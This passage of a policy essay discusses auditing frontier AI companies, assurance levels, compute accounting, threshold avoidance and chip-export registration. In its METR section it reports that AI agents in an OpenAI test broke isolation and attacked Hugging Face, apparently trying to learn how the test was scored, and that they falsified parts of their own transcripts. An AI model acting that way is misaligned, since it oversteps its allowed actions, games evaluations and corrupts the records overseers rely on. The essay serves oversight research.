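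*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for doing this. Its 48 authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, Bommasani and Casper, who have all written on thresholds, and staff of METR and other organisations that already assess AI companies. They know the work well, but some of their employers would gain from rules that made companies buy more assessments.

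### Checking rules, models and companies

An outsider can check whether a company follows its own rules, test what one of its models can do, or audit the whole organisation. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until it has tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In a compliance check, the auditor compares the date of the test with the date of the release. This is quick, but a company with weak rules can pass it, just as it can pass the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. In a model test, the auditor tries to get that help from the model, and learns only about that model. An organisational audit includes both, and also covers the company's other models, its computers, its security and how it makes decisions.

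Brundage and colleagues favour organisational audits for some of the same reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave for regulating companies rather than models, such as weak security and components that are dangerous only in combination. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An accurate audit of one model can also mislead if the company is running a riskier model elsewhere, or later changes the audited model's settings or gives it new tools.

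### What each kind of access can answer

Most outside testers have only had "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Krueger and colleagues argued that auditors should also have "white-box" access to a model's weights (its parameters) and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and the company's own test results. Later writers, including Brundage and colleagues, call partial access to the internals "grey-box".

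| Access | Questions it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can the model do a dangerous task when someone asks? | Whether a more skilled tester would get more out of it |
| Some internal states, fine-tuning, versions without safeguards | How capable would the model be if someone removed its safeguards? | Whether the company has other, stronger models |
| Weights and all internal states | Does the model have abilities that it doesn't show in tests? | What the company will build next |
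| Training records, staff and security logs | What is the company training, what could it train next, and could someone steal it? | Anything the company keeps off the record |

Queries give only a lower bound on a model's ability. An auditor who gets a working cyberattack out of the model has shown that it can produce one, but a more skilled person might succeed where an auditor fails. Because a refusal can look like inability, auditors also need a version of the model without safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of a dangerous task. If the model masters the task after a little training, someone who stole the weights could train it the same way.

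An auditor overseeing a company's capacity will find its records and staff more useful than its model weights. Studying the weights tells the auditor about a model that already exists, while records of how the company uses its chips can show what it is training now and how much it could train next. Brundage and colleagues call checking such records compute accounting.

Compute accounting is much better at ruling out secret giant training runs than secret medium-sized ones. For example, a company with 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of full speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If an auditor could account for 95% of these, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ would remain unexplained, enough to hide a training run above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ but not one above 10²⁶. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.2%.

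### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since the audit could conclude that its safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it could establish | What it could miss | Cost and readiness |
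|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | One system has no glaring faults | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undeclared models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
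| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undeclared training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company complies, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

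The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors look for mistakes and carelessness, and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. From AAL-3 up, they also look for deception. The authors recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, though they think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to check an agreement between the United States and China.

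An authority needs an AAL-3 audit to find out whether a registered company is running a secret project, but no auditor can yet provide one. An AAL-2 audit lets the authority check a sample of what the company has declared, but it would have to look for undeclared projects by other means.

Sampling detects widespread problems well but often misses rare ones. If a company has falsified 1% of its training logs, an auditor who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false log. If the company has hidden a single crucial record among 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and note that taking a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick might leave very little trace.

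An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Under one proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine each major training run or incident as it happens, and monitor a model's settings automatically. A certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. A finding that a group lacks some capacity for building prepotent AI should lapse in the same way.

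### How far present practice reaches

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those with privileged access usually had a few weeks, sometimes only days. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and the UK's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

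They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's later study of the pace of Anthropic's research is closer to AAL-2 in length and depth, but METR was not auditing the whole company.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped the company check its findings. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the agents' behaviour independently.

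The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to settle questions about how it had assembled the data and later to give them a fuller set. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

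The extra visits let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI had disclosed its involvement on 21 July, but METR's report made the scale much clearer to the public. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had been in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An audit that relies on logs may therefore use records that the AI system under examination has altered without the company's knowledge.

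OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or verify its claims. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

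OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR acknowledged that some of its editorial decisions took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in, but it stood by its findings.

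Reactions to these terms were mixed. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms for access" and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

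METR wants future investigators to have more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they should be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to find out which ones caused the behaviour. In August, METR could explain much of what had happened over a few days, but it could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

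### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a long period instead of visiting after an incident. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for frontier developers to host such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

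Brundage and colleagues suggest giving embedded auditors at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. American regulators already station people at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. An auditor who is there every day can notice a new training run before it produces results, and can hear from staff that a written rule is no longer followed. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. Rotating auditors would reduce this risk, though some of their knowledge of the company would be lost.

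How useful the pledges are depends on their terms. If a company chooses its evaluators, decides which models they see and approves what they publish, the evaluators could learn of a danger and be unable to warn anyone. Anthropic's cuts to what METR published in November illustrate the problem. Embedded evaluators would be more useful to an authority if they had the right to report to it directly, without the company's approval.

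### Ways to keep secrets

The simplest protection is a legal duty of confidentiality, with damages for a breach and professional penalties for the auditor. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work under such duties, so AI auditors could adopt them immediately. But penalties come after a leak, and a company that sues over stolen weights still can't get every copy deleted.

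Inspecting material on the developer's premises makes it harder to copy. Auditors can use monitored company computers or work in a "clean room", an isolated space for examining sensitive material. The company can also divide the evidence, so that one auditor sees the training data and another sees the security systems. No single auditor could then leak everything, but the lead auditor has to combine findings based on evidence they may not have seen. These methods are ready for use, and METR's investigators have worked on OpenAI's premises.

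Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Secure computing can protect both sides by using an enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. The method needs to become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

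Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less. Suppose a company wants to show that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It first publishes a "commitment", a digital fingerprint of its training records that would expose any later alteration. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the claim is true of those records without learning anything else about them. Researchers are developing such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but they still require too much computing to be practical at scale.

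Even a perfect proof would cover only the records the company had committed to. It would not reveal a second training run on other chips, so auditors would still need compute accounting or an informant inside the company. The statement being proved must also be precise enough to compute, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations" rather than "this company could not build a prepotent system."

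### The precedent of the chemical industry

Arms-control inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, including a private factory. The inspected state may limit what inspectors see through "managed access", and the treaty's Verification Annex lists precautions it may take. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter, and may restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance another way.

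AI inspectors could borrow most of this. A company could hide its model's design while inspectors chose which groups of servers to examine. Their instruments could show only whether a training run above an agreed size was under way. The duty to offer an alternative is perhaps the most valuable part, because it would prevent a company from ending an inquiry merely by calling something a trade secret.

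The precedent is stronger for routine inspections than for hostile ones. International inspectors have visited chemical plants thousands of times, but by the end of 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, although states had rehearsed them. There is also no test that can identify an AI system that people would be unable to stop, whereas a laboratory can identify a banned chemical in a sample. Managed access would therefore work best for checking facts such as how many chips a company has and how it uses them.

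### Building a profession of auditors

Brundage and colleagues identify four obstacles to their plan and make two recommendations on each.

Audits could become a formality. One proposed safeguard is for funders to pay for published reviews of audit quality, which would check, for instance, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Another is an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The overseer would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors.

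There are too few auditors. One proposal is to accredit them and give extra training to academics who already have the technical skills. It would also legally protect auditors who act in good faith. An audit firm is tiny compared with the companies it examines, and a single lawsuit over an unfavourable report could ruin it, so it might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. The protection would cover only auditors who followed accepted practice, and it should not leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for harm.

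Companies may have little reason to take part in audits. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and could settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, which would push customers towards audited models. The authors concede that such pressure may not be enough for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which revenue thresholds also miss. The obvious remedy would be a legal duty to accept audits, triggered by a company's resources.

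The last obstacle is technical. To address it, they recommend research on secure evaluation, on proving how a company used its chips, and on detecting changes to a model, followed by trials of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at the leading companies. They also recommend paying people to attack these verification tools before anyone relies on them.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A register like this would help developers and regulators find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained. It would not show that an auditor is competent, so it is better as a first step towards accreditation than as a substitute.

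### Who pays and who decides?

An auditor who depends on a company for fees, or for access to its next model, has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they examine and require a waiting period before people move between audit firms and those companies. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10 or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. A firm with equal-sized clients needs at least ten to keep each one at 10%, but only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. A firm specializing in frontier AI would have to audit nearly all of them or take on other work.

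Changing who pays the auditor may help more. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally a factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Judging an AI company is harder than measuring smoke, but the temptation to please a client is much the same. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend a particular way of paying auditors, though they list insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of funding.

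Auditors can also be too close to a government. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the test, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to "trusted partners", firms that get them early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

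The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch an error in the test or its application. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so well-connected companies could win a commercial advantage over smaller ones that need the models more. These partners would use the models, not audit them, and the government had not yet selected them when FAS published this.

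FAS recommends that the government publish criteria for the partners and have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests. A centre would report whether a model exceeded the threshold, or that it couldn't determine this, and the NSA's director would still decide. FAS suggests a budget of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. The centres have secure buildings and depend on the Department of Defense for money rather than on AI companies, so they would be much less independent when examining a military project.

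### Leaks and false assurance

Each auditor with access to a company's secrets is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor with several clients might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues propose matching access to the level of assurance, which would keep most secrets out of limited audits. An authority can reduce the risk further by asking only for what a decision requires. For example, it doesn't need a model's weights to find out how many chips a company rents.

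False assurance may do more harm than a leak, because it makes people less careful. Financial auditors approved the accounts of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard before both collapsed, and the public still tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud. Suppose 10% of companies are hiding a serious problem and a limited audit catches half of them. After a clean report, the chance that a company is hiding something falls only to about 5%. If the audit caught 90% of them, the chance would fall to about 1%.

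An audit report should therefore state its level of assurance, what the company refused to show, and when the conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full version to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. If a company withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, to keep secrecy from becoming an easy way to pass.

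## Could groups avoid the criteria, and how would they be found?

Apart from the danger of experiments on dominance, Critch and Krueger warn that publishing the criteria from Direction 26 could backfire in two ways. A published computing limit might encourage groups to acquire almost enough computing power to trigger registration, just as drivers tend to travel at or just below a posted speed limit. Malicious groups could also learn from the criteria what they need to acquire to build a prepotent system.

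### Behaviour just below a limit

Many duties in French labour law, such as setting up a works council, begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, so even a modest cost can keep firms under a threshold.

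A firm can avoid a rule that applies at 50 employees by not hiring past 49, or by employing 52 and reporting 49. Similarly, an AI developer can stay under a compute threshold by training a smaller model, which would probably be less capable, or it can underreport its training compute without changing the model.

Chip exports are a closer comparison. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with data exchange cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 matched the A100's processing speed, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

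A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it adopted performance density instead, which relates a chip's processing power to its area. The department also measures total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it handles. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which was 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the controls would have covered a chip of its density.

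Nvidia reduced only what the rule measured and kept much of what customers wanted. This is a worse sign for compute thresholds than the French result, because training compute is also a proxy, and developers can make models capable in other ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a similar complaint by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that such thresholds encourage companies to bring models below the threshold without making them less dangerous.

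There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid a law. About 20 models seemed to exceed Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, but their developers had little reason to stay below it at the time because the duties attached to it did not begin until August 2025.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect avoidance. The French economists had a headcount for each firm, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily appear anywhere between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵, which would hide a cluster of models just below the line. An authority with developers' own records could detect avoidance better by comparing the number of models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ with the number between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵, two bands of equal proportional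 width. Fifteen models in the lower band and three in the upper would be suspicious.

The incentive to avoid a duty depends on how burdensome it is. The Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule it proposed in 2024 would take the companies it covered a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million in computing alone, so few developers would accept a weaker model to avoid the paperwork. They have a much stronger motive to stay below the threshold when crossing it means frequent audits or gives a regulator the power to stop a release.

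### Correcting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that can raise a model's ability without a matching rise in its counted compute, and propose a correction for each.

Fine-tuning produced a measurable improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute. One proposal would therefore have American rules count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of that compute. This would create a second threshold that a developer could stay below. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning would count and bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be only 13% and would not count, although the true total would also be above 10²⁶. Counting all fine-tuning would remove this problem but require some extra record-keeping.

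Using an existing model to help train a new one can cut the compute required by up to ten times. Expanding a small trained model into a larger one can save between 20% and 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for the savings from both techniques. If a developer expands a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the equivalent from scratch is 3.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a 20% saving and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a 76% saving. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the model only if the regulator assumed the larger saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. A regulator could assume the largest plausible saving and let the developer present evidence for a smaller one.

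The last technique is to use more compute during inference, when the model runs. The paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. It recommends that regulators consider inference compute too, but a developer may not know before release how much its customers will use.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. Such a clause needs no correction for new techniques because it covers any technique, including future ones. The final bill left it out. The clause would have required developers to predict test results before training, and a compute threshold is meant to remove that uncertainty. It would work better as a backstop that applies after a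 developer has tested the finished model.

### Other legal remedies

A company might also divide itself or its training runs. Legislators can count all companies under common control together, as several laws already do for revenue, and add up every run that contributes to the same model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 counted the computing that went into a model, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal referred to any "training run" above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations could have argued that the proposal covered neither run.

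No list of avoidance techniques will be complete, so a law can include a general anti-avoidance clause, as many countries' tax laws do. The authority could then disregard any arrangement whose main purpose was to stay below a threshold. But purpose is hard to prove, and developers have good commercial reasons to use less computing. A company should be able to describe its plans in confidence and get a binding answer on whether the clause applies before it spends money on them.

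Officials could also name a specific group that the criteria miss. In April 2025, the American government told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, even though the chip met the published limits. This power is useful when no formula describes a group's capacity. But officials could also use it to punish a company they dislike, so any group they name should be entitled to reasons and an appeal.

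Naming a group also requires someone to act. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, after the case became a political scandal.

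Duties that increase in steps reduce the benefit of staying just below any one threshold. Suppose a law's duties cost $10 million a year in total and all begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could save the full $10 million by cutting the run by about 9%. If the duties came in five steps of $2 million each, it could save only $2 million by staying below the next step. The 2023 chip rule included such a step by requiring sellers of certain chips below the main limit to notify the government before selling them. An AI law could require a short notice from developers whose runs use between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

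Critch and Krueger suggest setting the criteria on the assumption that many groups will operate just short of them. If regulators are worried about models equivalent to those trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and expect developers to save up to tenfold by reusing older models, they could set the threshold at 10²⁵. They would need a larger margin if savings from several techniques multiplied. For example, tenfold savings from reuse and about fourfold from expansion would make about 40-fold, though nobody has established that developers can combine them fully. A wide margin would include many groups that pose no danger, which is a small burden if they only have to register but a large one if they must be audited.

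### What to publish

The warning about malicious groups applies mainly to research on which combinations of capacities are sufficient to build prepotent AI. Such a group would learn very little from a compute threshold, because it is common knowledge that leading models need large numbers of chips.

An authority would have to publish the threshold, because developers can't obey a limit they don't know. It could still keep secret the research that explains why certain combinations are dangerous and the signs its staff use to choose whom to investigate. Tax offices similarly keep secret how they select suspicious returns. Notifying a group individually also avoids revealing to other groups how it was identified. Since the public can't judge secret criteria, a court or legislative committee with access to them should check that officials apply them fairly.

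### The American attempt to register hardware

Executive Order 14110 required reports about hardware as well as models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. The Commerce Department first collected information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024).

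The proposal had two triggers: a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A person or organisation that met either trigger, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the department that quarter. The department would then have asked about training plans, security, who held the model's parameters, and safety test results, with replies due within 30 days. Under the executive order, those tests were to include whether a model could replicate itself.

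The criterion was a good one for capacity because it had no revenue test, expressly included universities and research centres, and covered plans. A laboratory could not avoid it by having no product, and the government got some warning of planned work. A group that fell below the triggers would also have had to confirm its position for seven more quarters, which would have discouraged developers from staying close to the triggers.

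The cluster threshold was high, however, at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% of full speed. A group with 50,000 H100s would be well below the threshold but could do the same in two months. To identify every group that could complete such a run within a year, the threshold would have to be about 8,000 H100s.

The department's proposal also changed which machines count as one cluster. The executive order counted only machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The proposal dropped the single-site condition, which would have made it harder to avoid the criteria by spreading a cluster over several buildings, but it raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. Machines with slower connections would not have counted, even if better methods later made it practical to train a model across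 them.

The department thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the triggers in 2024. It would have kept their answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order two months later, and no final rule appears to have followed.

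### The rule on rented computing

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule with a different purpose. It is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting advanced American chips in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), after the United States limited sales to China, demand for chips rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres rented computing to Chinese companies.

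Suppliers will need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for a year, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Europe's threshold for a single model.

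Several parts of the rule address avoidance. It classifies a customer by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so using a foreign subsidiary doesn't change the result. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on a restricted company's behalf. It adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work as a unified whole. The Commerce Department can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular items.

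If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. This is perhaps the most useful idea to borrow, because a similar presumption in an AI law would prevent a group from staying off a register by declining to answer questions.

### A much lower line

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. States would also have to declare clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep them where inspectors could monitor their use.

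The table compares the three hardware lines on the assumption that chips run at 40% of full speed and each need about 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Proposal | Approximate line in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the line | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |
| US rule on rented computing, 2026 | 750 | 13 months | 1 megawatt |
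| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 16 | 50 years | 22 kilowatts |

MIRI's low threshold would give inspectors years to find a hidden cluster, since 16 H100s would take about five years to reach even the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so a great many universities and businesses would have to declare their machines. That burden would be excessive for a national register meant to find the few groups that could build a prepotent system, though it might be proportionate if governments had agreed to stop all work towards superintelligence, as MIRI wants.

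### Finding groups that do not report

A group that ignores its duty to register still has to get chips, house them and power them, and other people keep records of each step.

Chip sales are a good starting point for finding groups that avoid the criteria, because few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of good that nuclear suppliers control. He proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner, with random checks. An authority could then total the chips under each ultimate owner. For example, it could find that one parent controlled 48,000 chips through twelve companies whose individual purchases of 4,000 looked unremarkable.

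The 2026 rule would create some of these records. It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients if the supplier reports each sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports must include the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity.

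Sales records don't show where a chip goes after it is sold. Lau and colleagues report that in November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a message from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must be within about 1,000 kilometres of that computer. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in.

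If a group rents its chips, the cloud provider knows who pays and how many chips they use. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose that American providers report foreign customers who trained large models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes from earlier research that providers can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A register would need only the customer's name and total computing power.

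Belfield describes a check on the chips in a data centre that also reveals little about the work being done. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is occupied, not what it is calculating. Legitimate work could also delay an answer, so a failed check should lead to questions before any penalty.

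Large data centres also use enough electricity to be noticed. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In a January 2025 ChinaTalk discussion, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. That capacity could supply about two million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

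Satellite images can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines on this scale, but not who uses the machines inside or whether those machines train models or store photographs. Power data and satellite images are therefore most useful as leads that investigators can compare with chip sales and customer records.

Outsiders can use public evidence to estimate how many chips a developer uses, as Epoch AI has done for five leading developers. By its median estimates, each developer's chips totalled at least six times the 2024 proposal's cluster threshold. These estimates are a good check on what well-known companies report, but they are much less useful for finding unknown groups because they cover companies that already attract attention.

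### Dispersed and secret computing

Belfield assumes that leading models will keep needing large, visible concentrations of chips, and accepts that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling. If a group could train one model across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, a rule applied to each site separately would not capture the combined total of 100,000 chips.

Counting linked sites together helps catch a single training run spread across them, but not research that can be done on unconnected sites. A company could run separate experiments on 7,000 H100s at ten unconnected sites, each with 700 chips and below the 2026 limit. A capacity register should therefore count all the computing a group can use, whether or not the machines are connected. This is more effective than trying to define a cluster perfectly, because a group that disperses its chips still has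 to buy or rent the same number.

Chips can also come from suppliers outside the system. If the Chinese company Huawei sold its Ascend chips to a laboratory in China, American sales records would not show how many. Data centres may also open elsewhere when one country tightens its rules. The Commerce Department can add countries to its list of five, but it will usually do so after the data centres have opened there.

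A government's secret project is harder to find than a company's, because a government can exempt its own laboratories and order power companies to keep quiet. Other states would have to rely on intelligence, satellites or an inspection agreement. Larger projects would be easier to find. Belfield expected that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would need only about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, which a state could hide on a military base.

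### Costs and legal authority

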